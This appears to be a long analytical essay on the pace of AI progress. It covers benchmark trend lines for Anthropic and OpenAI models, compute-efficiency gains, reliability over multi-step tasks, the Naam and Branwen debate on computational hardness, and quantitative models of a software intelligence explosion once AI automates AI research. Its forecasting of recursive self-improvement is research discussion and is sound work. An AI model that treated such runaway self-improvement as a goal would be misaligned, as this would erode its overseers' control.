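In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on new AI models, instead thinks Mythos Preview is above trend because it is larger than the Opus models and can make use of the extra size. His main evidence is that Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days later, scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. A general method that reduced the compute needed for any result should have raised both models' scores, if Anthropic had used it for both.

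Later models fit this pattern. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic scored Opus 4.7 at 154.1, Opus 4.8 at 155.5 and Mythos Preview at 158.3 on the same set of tests. The company's next frontier model, Claude Mythos 5, scored 161.29, against 158.91 for Mythos Preview in the same edition of the index. According to Anthropic, the two newer Opus models are on the old trend line, while both Mythos models are above it by a similar amount. It concludes that the old line has moved up by the size of the Mythos Preview jump and has not become steeper.

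A difference in size would produce two roughly parallel lines, one for each class of model. The human research and the extra size may also have worked together, for example if the research made a larger model worth training. Outsiders guess that training Mythos Preview took around 10^27 operations, which is roughly in line with the long-run trend for the industry's largest runs but possibly well above Anthropic's own trend. If so, much of the jump came from using more compute, and an efficiency gain may have played only a small part.

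The evidence against a faster pace is weaker than Anthropic's conclusion suggests. If the pace had doubled after Mythos Preview, the gap above the old trend line would have grown by only about 2.3 points every two months, while the 95% range for Mythos 5 extends about four points in either direction. Results from one more model could rule out a sustained fourfold increase in pace, but ruling out a doubling would take several models.

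These comparisons hold only within one edition of the index, because Anthropic refits the whole scale whenever it adds models, which can change the scores of old models. abstatisticalconsulting points out in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* that in the first edition, the company mistakenly gave the fixed score of 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the June version. This changed the other scores, but stretching the scale uniformly doesn't change ratios of slopes.

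### Claude Fable 5.2 and the limits of release data

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on the public ECI in November 2026, scoring 174 against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*The Epoch Brief*, 11 November 2026). The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points equal about four months of progress. The discontinuity is smaller than four months, because the calculation subtracts the time since GPT-6 Astra came out. Within days, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new record.

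Neither Anthropic model comes close to a one-year discontinuity on these measures. This fits the earlier calculation that a tenfold efficiency gain would be worth less than a year at recent growth rates. But a laboratory could still have made a tenfold discovery, because a new model combines everything its developer has learned since the previous one, along with any increase in compute. Twelve improvements of 1.2 times each multiply to about 9, so a dozen small discoveries can produce almost the same score as one tenfold discovery.

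Release dates add more noise. At 13.6 points a year, a two-month delay lowers a model's position relative to the trend by 2.3 points. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later, it would have been 3.5 points above the line instead of 5.8. A company that holds back a strong model therefore makes its progress look smoother than it was, and two releases close together can look like a sudden acceleration. Epoch AI's 2026 report checked for the effect of closely spaced releases by filling in the days between them, and its main findings still held.

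Even perfect dates and full disclosure of compute would not settle whether new methods made the scaling curve steeper or produced a series of fixed savings. Telling these apart requires knowing what the old methods would have achieved at the new budgets, which released models rarely show. For example, we can't tell from GPT-5's score how well GPT-4's methods would have worked with ten times GPT-4's compute. To find out, a developer would have to train an old design again at a modern scale.

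## When a small step in capability has large effects

A model's ability can rise in equal steps without its usefulness doing the same. Sam Altman makes a strong version of this claim in *Three Observations*. Alongside his logarithmic rule, he says that as intelligence increases linearly, its social and economic value grows super-exponentially. He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

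The two rules are compatible. Suppose ability is A = a + b·log₁₀(C), where C is compute, and value grows exponentially with ability, so V = e^(kA). Then

V = constant · C^(kb/2.303),

which is a power of compute. If the power is above 1, each tenfold increase in compute raises value more than tenfold, so logarithmic returns in ability become increasing returns in money. Value that grew super-exponentially with ability would eventually outgrow any fixed power of compute.

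Altman offers no measurements for either rule. In his Forethought essay, Ord more cautiously suggests that financial returns might scale much better than the usual measures of quality. If they grew faster than spending, that would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. Whether they do depends on how ability turns into completed work.

### Tasks at the edge of a model's ability

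Suppose the chance of success on a task rises from 10% to 90% over one order of magnitude of effective compute, the width that the online IQ estimate assumed for a typical benchmark. The odds of success then rise from 1/9 to 9, so on a logistic curve each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by 81. A task with a 0.1% chance of success has odds of about 0.001. A tenfold increase in compute raises those odds to 0.081, or a 7.5% chance.

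The table compares this steep curve with a much flatter one, based on the average slope that Ho and colleagues found.

| Chance of success before a tenfold gain | After, if the odds rise 81-fold | After, if the odds rise 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.5% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 45% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 14% |
| 50% | 98.8% | 60% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 99.3% |

One tenfold gain is enough to take a system from usually failing a task to usually succeeding on the steep curve, while the same change takes about eleven tenfold gains on the flat curve. The last column comes from whole benchmarks, and a single task could well have a steeper curve. But large threshold effects depend on the factor of 81, which comes from a rough estimate.

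On the steep curve, a small step in capability barely changes the success rate of a task that already succeeds 99% of the time, but it cuts failures from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 8,000. That matters if failures are expensive or the task is part of a longer job.

Total output can rise smoothly even if each task has a sharp threshold. If the difficulties of valuable tasks are spread evenly along the ability scale, each tenfold increase in compute makes roughly the same number of new tasks solvable, so total output rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. It rises faster only if many valuable tasks have similar difficulty, if harder tasks are worth more, or if solving some tasks makes others possible. The first system to reach a new level of difficulty may also produce larger gains at first than it can sustain, because many easy opportunities have just come within reach.

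### Reliability over long tasks

Small improvements matter more when a job has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and any mistake ruins the job, a job of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% therefore raises the success rate of a 100-step job from 37% to 90%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this into a formula for the longest job that a model completes with probability s:

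H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a 50% chance of success, the horizon H is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 steps at 99.9%. When reliability is high, the horizon is almost inversely proportional to the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon.

A test of single steps can therefore show slowing progress while the horizon grows exponentially. As the horizon doubles from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and then 16, the reliability required per step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. The gains shrink from 21 percentage points to 4, but each one doubles the length of job the model can do.

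A tenfold efficiency gain would probably not raise reliability from 99% to 99.9%. Ho and colleagues' slopes imply that tenfold more compute multiplies the time horizon by about four. If the formula holds, the error rate then falls fourfold, from 1% to 0.25%, and a 100-step job succeeds 78% of the time. Reaching 99.9% would take about 46 times the compute.

The formula assumes that reliability stays constant throughout a job and that models never correct their mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested how real models behave on a very simple task. Each model received a list pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it received one word, looked up the word's number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so failures mostly reflected mistakes in carrying out the steps.

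The tests covered four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model and three of Google's Gemma 3. All except the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first step, and larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. The benefit of size did not appear to shrink, though four sizes are too few to establish a scaling law. But even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. If accuracy per step were constant, reaching 50% at turn 15 would imply about 95.5% accuracy on each step, well below the model's near-perfect accuracy on the first.

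Reliability fell partly because the models' own mistakes led to more mistakes. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted into the record of earlier turns, the lower the models' accuracy was on the hundredth turn. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled long, error-free records well but still suffered from this effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong, so a change in how models work fixed a problem that increasing their size had not.

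In a separate test, models had to add up as many numbers as they could in a single turn while staying at least 80% accurate. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the formula, these horizons correspond to 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% reliability per step. GPT-5's horizon was five times as long as Claude's, with an implied reliability only about 0.04 percentage points higher.

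Adding numbers from a list is far simpler than most work, and an ordinary program can do it perfectly. Real jobs also allow corrections, which can raise success as much as a better model can. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects nine in ten of those errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it completes a 100-step job about 90% of the time.

### Better models or more copies

Suppose a new method makes a model ten times cheaper to train and run. The developer can put the saving into training and get a model one step more capable, or keep its capability the same and run ten times as many copies. Capability grows with the logarithm of the saving, but the number of copies grows in proportion to it. A tenfold gain can therefore modestly improve what one model can do, or greatly increase how much work all the copies can do.

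A method that reduces only the cost of training adds fewer copies. If a tenfold saving in training comes equally from fewer parameters and less data, the model has about a third as many parameters, and the same budget pays for about three times as many copies. If the model stays the same size, the developer can add copies only by moving money from training to running them. A developer that had spent equally on both could run 1.9 times as many.

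More copies help most when someone can check their answers. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, ten independent tries succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%.

For a rare success like this, ten tries multiply the chance by almost ten. Using the saving to train a better model instead would raise the chance to 45% on the steep curve in the earlier table, but only to 1.5% on the flat one. So a better model raises the chance more than ten tries do only if one step in ability multiplies the odds by more than about ten.

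The tries also have to be independent. If the 1% success rate means that a model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest, more tries don't help. Even independent tries eventually add little, because the chance of at least one success is 63% after a hundred tries and already 99% after five hundred.

A developer who can't check answers can let the copies vote, but the most common answer will usually be wrong if each copy is right only 1% of the time. Sinha and colleagues tried majority voting on their addition task with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, using as much text in total as step-by-step reasoning would have needed. Voting helped only slightly and fell well short of step-by-step reasoning. They note that voting works better in some other areas, including mathematics.

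Long jobs also limit how much extra copies help. At 99% reliability per step, a 1,000-step job succeeds about 0.004% of the time, and ten attempts raise this only to 0.04%. If the model can check each step and has two independent tries at it, reliability per step rises to 99.99% and the whole job succeeds about 90% of the time. So frequent checks can help far more than extra attempts at the whole job.

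Some work must also happen in order. If a tenth of a project cannot be split up, ten workers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, and a thousand finish it only 9.9 times as fast. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, does not include the time workers spend coordinating. It also applies to copies that do AI research, whose results could further improve efficiency.

### Naam's argument from hard problems

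The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam doubts that greater intelligence would have explosive effects. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, written before modern language models, he argues that the most interesting problems become much harder as they grow. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when computational chemistry began in the 1950s, but chemists still cannot model large molecules exactly. Even the fastest approximate methods take time proportional to the square of the problem's size.

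In a follow-up post, Naam suggests that increasing intelligence may be exponentially hard and gives the travelling salesman problem as an example of exponential difficulty. The problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. If a problem of size n takes 2^n operations, a thousandfold speedup adds only ten to the largest n a computer can handle. The table shows the problem size a computer can handle after a speedup if it could previously handle size 100.

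| Time needed for size n | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1 million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 316 | 3,162 | 100,000 |
| n³ | 215 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2^n | 103 | 110 | 120 |

The bottom row has the same shape as logarithmic returns to training compute.

Naam applies the idea to AI that designs better AI. He calculates that if the difficulty grows as the square of intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its human designers could build one 40% more intelligent than itself. The next generation would improve by only 19%, and later generations would approach twice the first AI's intelligence. A simple model reproduces these figures. It sets the human team's intelligence at 1, gives every designer the same amount of time, and assumes that designing an AI of intelligence I takes I² units of work. The AIs' intelligence then rises from 2 to 2.83 to 3.36, and approaches 4.

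The limit of 4 exists because each AI designs its successor from scratch. If an AI could start from its own design and only had to work out the improvement, the same square law would give steady growth with no limit. Naam would still be right that progress need not explode.

### Branwen's reply

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen breaks this kind of argument into separate premises:

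- Most important tasks are computationally hard.
- Nobody can solve hard tasks except at small sizes.
- The best solver can therefore handle only slightly larger problems than its rivals.
- Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
- Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

Another premise is that if each AI has only a small effect, their combined effect is also small. Branwen considers every premise in the list doubtful or false.

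His strongest reply is that when an important task has been proved hard, the proof usually concerns exact answers in the worst case, while people often need only a good answer to an ordinary case. Researchers have solved a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. People can also change the problem, as when a warehouse owner paints lines on the floor so that robots don't need to see as well as human workers.

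Branwen also points out that complexity theory ignores constant factors. Better code and specialised chips can make a program orders of magnitude faster, and a powerful AI could use more hardware. These advantages matter much more in the top two rows of the table than in the bottom row, where a millionfold speedup raises the solvable problem size only from 100 to 120. Constant factors are therefore a weak reply if a task really is exponentially hard, and Branwen's case depends on avoiding exact solutions.

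He argues that a small advantage can bring large rewards when it decides a competition. A runner can win a race by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company with slightly better routes can undercut rivals whose profit margins are only a few per cent. Human brains have about 113 times as many neurons as cat brains, or two orders of magnitude more, but humans have had vastly more influence on the world. The comparison is loose, because elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans. Much of human influence has also accumulated over time, as people built on knowledge from earlier generations.

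Branwen also uses accumulation to answer the claim that small rewards make little difference in the long run. He estimates that the chess program Komodo would score about 94% in single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If we ignore draws, Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. But not every small advantage becomes decisive. An investor whose wealth grows about 1% faster each year than a rival's is only about 64% richer after fifty years.

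Finally, Branwen argues that AI could change the world through the number of copies alone. A world-class human Go player takes more than fifteen years to train, whereas anyone with the right computer can copy a Go program. This argument doesn't require AI to solve harder problems than people can, but its strength depends on how much of the work the copies can divide among themselves and check.

### A barrier that fell

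Branwen also notes that the belief that some problems are hard rests on unproved conjectures. In October 2026, AI systems refuted one of the best known, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can be assigned values that satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition joins three variables or their negations with "or".

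The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time, where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm needs at most about

2^(K·n·log log n / √(log n)),

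where K is a constant, multiplied by a power of the formula's length. The fraction log log n / √(log n) approaches zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any positive c. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), one of the company's internal models had already found another such algorithm on 16 October, without human input.

Computer scientists had believed many such assumptions partly because nobody had disproved them. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces an earlier draft that makes this point about several hardness conjectures and adds that years of failed attempts are not mathematical evidence. The refutation shows that AI can disprove such an assumption. It also weakens any forecast that treats an unproved lower bound as a permanent limit on AI.

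The new algorithm has no practical use because its advantage appears only on impossibly large problems. With base-2 logarithms, the fraction in the exponent is about 0.97 for a million variables and reaches one half only at 2^256 variables. The constant K reduces the advantage further. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using OpenAI's parameter choices, that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the number of variables and clauses reaches 2^131,071. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store such an input.

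Practical programs for 3-SAT had already made the theoretical barrier less important. They often solve very large formulas by learning from failed partial solutions, and Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will beat them. Unlike a constant-factor efficiency gain, the refutation changes how running time grows at enormous sizes but saves no time at any size people can use.

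It also doesn't undermine Naam's own example. The best exact algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2^n time in the worst case, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. It is still unknown whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

Other barriers have turned out to be real. In October 2026, OpenAI lowered the exponent for multiplying large matrices to 2.25, so the number of operations for n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^2.25. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that a month later OpenAI proved this exponent optimal for the standard model of arithmetic computation. Faster chips and better code can still speed up matrix multiplication despite this limit.

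Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, traces the gap between theory and practice to a failure to define efficiency properly. In 1965 the mathematician Jack Edmonds wanted to call an algorithm efficient if it performed adequately, which is roughly the dictionary sense, but he had no precise definition. Computer scientists later focused on growth rates, which they could prove theorems about but which don't show whether an algorithm will finish in time to be useful.

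### The premises that matter most

The dispute depends most on whether valuable work requires exact solutions to worst-case problems. If it does, Naam's argument for exponential difficulty is hard to rebut. Complexity is still a useful guide to how much computation is needed in areas such as exact simulation of quantum systems.

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, had argued that some mathematical problems are so hard that people who work on them need never fear running out of work. Branwen replied that chess and Go are also computationally hard, and that machines already play both better than people. AI has since found proofs of important open problems without a general method for finding proofs quickly, which is strong evidence for Branwen's view. Fortnow had expected a long wait even for AI that could fill in the details of his own proofs. He now asks what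 P = NP would let us do, apart from breaking codes, that we can't already do by other methods.

The premise about rewards is harder to settle because the reward for a small gain in capability varies by activity. A trading firm that is slightly faster than its rivals may take most of the profit from a trade, while a farmer with slightly better weather forecasts may get only a slightly better harvest. Altman's super-exponential claim requires rewards to rise steeply with capability across much of the economy, and examples from chess and racing cannot establish that.

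## What happens when efficiency gains speed up research

Gains in AI research could compound, because a better AI system can help find the next improvement. While people do the research, a one-off efficiency gain moves AI forward a step but need not change the pace of progress. Once AI systems do the research, a gain that makes them cheaper to run also means that the same budget can run more AI researchers.

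### The feedback model

Let S be software efficiency and R the total research effort that has gone into a field so far. A common economic model of innovation relates them by a power law:

S = R^r.

The exponent r measures the returns to research. Doubling R multiplies S by 2^r, which is about 2.3 at r = 1.2 and 1.7 at r = 0.8.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort grows in proportion to S:

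dR/dt = c·S,

where c is a constant. Each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it. It therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time to a thousandfold gain, if the first doubling takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | about 2 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
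| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 3.4 months |

Efficiency doublings slow down when r is below 1, keep a steady pace when r is exactly 1, and speed up when r is above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can now run two AIs. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and an endless series of doublings would be over within eight months.

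Efficiency can't become infinite. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall towards zero as software approaches the physical limits of the hardware, but they see no reason for those limits to lie just above the level of the first AI that can do all AI research. Progress can also be fast even when r is below the threshold. At r = 0.7, with a first doubling that takes a month, software would become about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year.

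The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not its initial speed. *Why AI may not foom*, a 2012 essay that described the same three cases, imagined an AI able to do as much research as the whole human field. If people had needed 80 years to develop its software, the AI would need more than 50 years to double the software's quality. That starting workforce now looks far too small. Leading companies employ thousands of people, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. Forethought assumes that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and its rough guess is that the doubling time would initially fall to a month or two.

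### Copies and quality

The acceleration comes from effort growing in proportion to efficiency. More copies of an AI researcher have that effect, but a small improvement in each copy may not. Suppose a company keeps the number of copies fixed and uses every gain to make them more capable, and that each copy's research output rises with the logarithm of efficiency. The following derivation is original, as are those for one-off gains below. Effort is now

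dR/dt = c·(1 + b·ln S),

where b sets how much quality matters. R grows only a little faster than it would with a fixed human workforce, and the growth rate of S falls towards zero. Each doubling eventually takes about 2^(1/r) times as long as the last, or 1.8 times at r = 1.2. No value of r, however high, produces a runaway.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls a similar case the "intelligence fizzle". An AI that puts work w into improving itself gets back log(w), then log(w + log(w)) when it reinvests the gain, and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the sequence begins 6.908, 6.915 and then hardly grows. Yudkowsky presents this as one position in the debate without endorsing it.

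To cover the cases in between, let effort grow as S^q. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − q) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates if r·q is above 1. Extra copies alone give q = 1, but q is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. It is also lower for a method that saves only training compute, because a tenfold saving may allow only about three times as many copies, which makes q about one half. q rises above 1 if better models also do more research per copy and their output grows as a power of efficiency instead of a logarithm. Many published estimates combine r and q, so much of the disagreement about r is really about q.

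### A windfall or a head start

The effect of a one-off gain on the pace depends on how the gain changes the supply of remaining ideas. In the basic model, with q = 1, the growth rate of S is r·c·S/R. Suppose a discovery multiplies S by k.

If the discovery does not make later ideas harder to find, R does not change. The growth rate then rises by the full factor of k, because k times as many researchers are working on the same problems.

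If the discovery only brings forward improvements that researchers would have found later, the field has also used up those ideas. It now stands where it would have stood after k^(1/r) times as much research, so the growth rate changes by

k / k^(1/r) = k^((r − 1)/r).

| Returns to research (r) | Pace after a tenfold windfall | Pace after a tenfold gain brought forward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | 0.10 times |
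| 0.8 | 10 times | 0.56 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 10 times | 1.47 times |
| 1.9 | 10 times | 3.0 times |

An efficiency gain that arrives early moves the field further along the same path. At r = 0.8, progress after a tenfold gain slows to 0.56 of its earlier pace, but it would have slowed that much anyway by the time efficiency had risen tenfold. If the next doubling was going to take 30 days, the tenfold gain puts the field about four months ahead at r = 0.8 and about three months ahead at r = 1.2.

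Above r = 1, a k-fold windfall divides the remaining time to any later level of R by k. At r = 1.2, for example, a tenfold windfall would cut the wait for a runaway from nine months to less than one. Below r = 1, there is still no runaway, and the extra pace fades as ideas become harder to find. But the lead keeps growing toward k^(1/(1 − r)) times the efficiency the field would otherwise have had. At r = 0.8, a tenfold windfall eventually becomes a 100,000-fold lead.

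Real discoveries probably fall between these extremes. If a share w of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, is a windfall and the rest comes from ideas brought forward, the pace of research is multiplied by k^(1 − (1 − w)/r). At r = 0.8, a windfall share of 20% is enough to keep the pace from falling. With a share of 50% at the same r, a tenfold gain makes research 2.4 times as fast. A new architecture that leaves all the usual work on data and optimizers still to do is closer to a windfall, while a batch of improvements that several laboratories were about to find is closer to a head start.

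The effect of an efficiency gain also depends on how much of the research AI systems are doing when it arrives. If they supply 1% of research effort and people supply the rest, a tenfold gain raises total effort by only 9%. If they supply 10%, it raises total effort by 90%, and at full automation total effort rises tenfold. The same discovery could therefore cause only a one-time step in progress if made today, but lastingly speed up progress if made a few years from now.

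### Yudkowsky on one-time gains

Yudkowsky discusses one-time gains while asking whether AI could surpass humans by as much as humans surpass chimpanzees. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have landed on the Moon, but there are also many more humans, and they share knowledge through speech and writing. If most of the human advantage came from crossing a threshold of communication, better brains may explain little of it, and crossing that threshold again could not be expected to bring the same returns.

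Yudkowsky considers the reply that humans may be only 1% of the way past the threshold, because AIs could copy themselves and transfer whole skills to one another. A counterargument is that going from no shared knowledge to a little might multiply a civilisation's output far more than going from a little to nearly perfect sharing. But that would make it hard to explain why the printing press seems to have brought larger returns than writing did.

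A second possible threshold is generality, the idea that a human-level mind can already think about anything thinkable. Yudkowsky finds this much less convincing, because many people try to learn linear algebra and fail.

Yudkowsky notes that every improvement is in a sense a one-time gain, because "you cannot invent the steam engine twice". The important question is whether such gains are about to stop. He accepts that humans have crossed important thresholds, but he is extremely sceptical that none remain. Humans cannot expand onto new hardware, rewrite their own source code or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error. He concedes that it is hard to confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains from growth records alone.

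Yudkowsky's argument makes further gains plausible, but it doesn't establish how much effort each would take, which is what r measures. It also suggests a kind of one-time gain that the simple model leaves out. Language changed how quickly people could build on one another's work, and full automation of AI research would likewise change who does the work. After that change, efficiency gains would increase research effort from then on.

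### Estimates of the returns to research

While people do the research, we can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Forethought collects estimates for several fields, most of them by Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
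| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs for Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. It compares a median efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. All the estimates measure effort by something like a headcount, which misses changes in researchers' ability.

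Eth and Davidson then use their judgement to adjust for what these figures leave out. Post-training and faster inference multiply the gains from better training, perhaps by up to two. Better capabilities, as opposed to cheaper copies, might add another factor of two. That gives a range of about 1 to 4. They lower it to about 0.5 to 2 for constant hardware, because in the past researchers had ever more chips for experiments and could pick easy improvements at each new scale. Within this final range, progress could either fizzle out or accelerate rapidly.

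An informal online estimate based directly on language models assumes that each year software improves 3.5-fold, compute grows fourfold, and labour grows 1.6-fold after a discount for working in parallel. Its author guessed that a tenfold cut in compute would make researchers 2.5 times slower, which implies weights of 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labour. Total research input then grows by a factor of 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, or about 2.3 a year, and r is ln(3.5)/ln(2.3), or 1.5. If only labour can grow, the relevant figure is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, or 0.99 if software improves fourfold a year instead of 3.5-fold.

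The author's first result was more favourable because of an algebra mistake, which a reader corrected. The discussion then turned to capability. If each doubling of training efficiency produces about two doublings of research labour, the 0.9 becomes 1.8. The author initially put the probability of a runaway driven by software alone at 50% and ended at about 60%. Another participant started from the 1.4 for image recognition, raised it to 4 for better capabilities and post-training, and lowered it to 1.2 for fixed hardware and steeper diminishing returns. An even spread on a logarithmic scale across that participant's range of 0.4 to 3.6 implies a 58% chance that r is above 1.

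In the Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho makes two corrections to estimates of r, one that raises it and one that lowers it. Many estimates assume that software improves threefold a year, but Ho's best guess is tenfold. Since r is a ratio of logarithmic growth rates, this change multiplies it by ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1, if the figure for research effort stays the same. However, some methods save more compute at larger scales, so the estimates also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. Those gains would stop growing if the supply of chips stopped growing.

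The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues gives a rough size for that second correction. They found a gain of about 20-fold at 10^16 operations and 3,360-fold at the 2023 frontier. On a logarithmic scale the smaller gain is 37% of the larger, so growth in compute supplied the other 63%. Multiplying 2.1 by 0.37 gives about 0.8, and an estimate of 1.4 would become 1.1. The corrections nearly cancel here, but the result depends on the starting scale and leaves out gains from better data, which may not need larger training runs. Ho thinks a runaway could perhaps come from better training environments alone.

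Chan and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, cite more recent estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half of full automation.

How quickly progress accelerates depends heavily on where r falls in that range. In the basic model, the pace of progress rises tenfold once efficiency has grown by a factor of 10^(r/(r − 1)), which is about 130 at r = 1.9 but a million at r = 1.2. If software efficiency began by growing at Ho's rate of tenfold a year, this would take about 10 months at r = 1.9 and 2.3 years at r = 1.2. A physical limit or a slow fall in r is therefore much more likely to stop the acceleration when r is just above 1.

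### Experiments need chips

The basic model treats research as pure thought, but AI researchers also use compute to run experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask how far labour can replace this compute, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more labour can largely make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, the shortage eventually limits how much extra labour helps.

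The table gives an original example with equal weights on labour and compute. It holds compute fixed and multiplies research labour by 100.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Increase in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times |

In the bottom row, even unlimited labour would only double research effort. A runaway would then be possible only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible, since it would have allowed human researchers to produce a runaway by themselves.

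Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives σ = 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute replace each other easily. But the companies' largest models also grew, which made near-full-scale experiments more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

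The data are too limited to show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had a single report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024. They therefore assumed that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training in every year. This implies that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, which makes the pessimistic estimate especially fragile.

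Forethought replies that software gains also reduce the compute that experiments need. If better algorithms let a laptop train a model of GPT-3's size, every researcher with a laptop can run that experiment. This helps if experiments of a fixed size stay informative, but not if experiments must keep up with the frontier, because the same algorithms improve the frontier model just as much.

Researchers could also extrapolate from smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't change the conditions for a runaway. For experiments to keep pace with a hundredfold increase in labour, AI researchers would have to learn as much from runs a hundred times smaller, at about one hundred-thousandth of frontier compute. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train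 GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

Better researchers would waste less compute by catching bugs before a run starts and stopping experiments as soon as the result is clear. They could also move to work that needs little training, such as writing better tools and instructions for existing models. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured their size. Ho expects compute to be a strong bottleneck and leans towards thinking a runaway won't happen, though he sees about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year. Even in Anthropic's scenario of an AI that fully improves itself, compute is the one limit on its pace, according to The Decoder.

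### Training time and other delays

A training run for a leading model can take three months or more. If every new generation needs such a run, there can be at most four generations a year, regardless of the number of researchers. Progress could still accelerate if each generation brought a larger improvement than the last, but there would be a limit to how much each one could contribute to research before its successor was ready.

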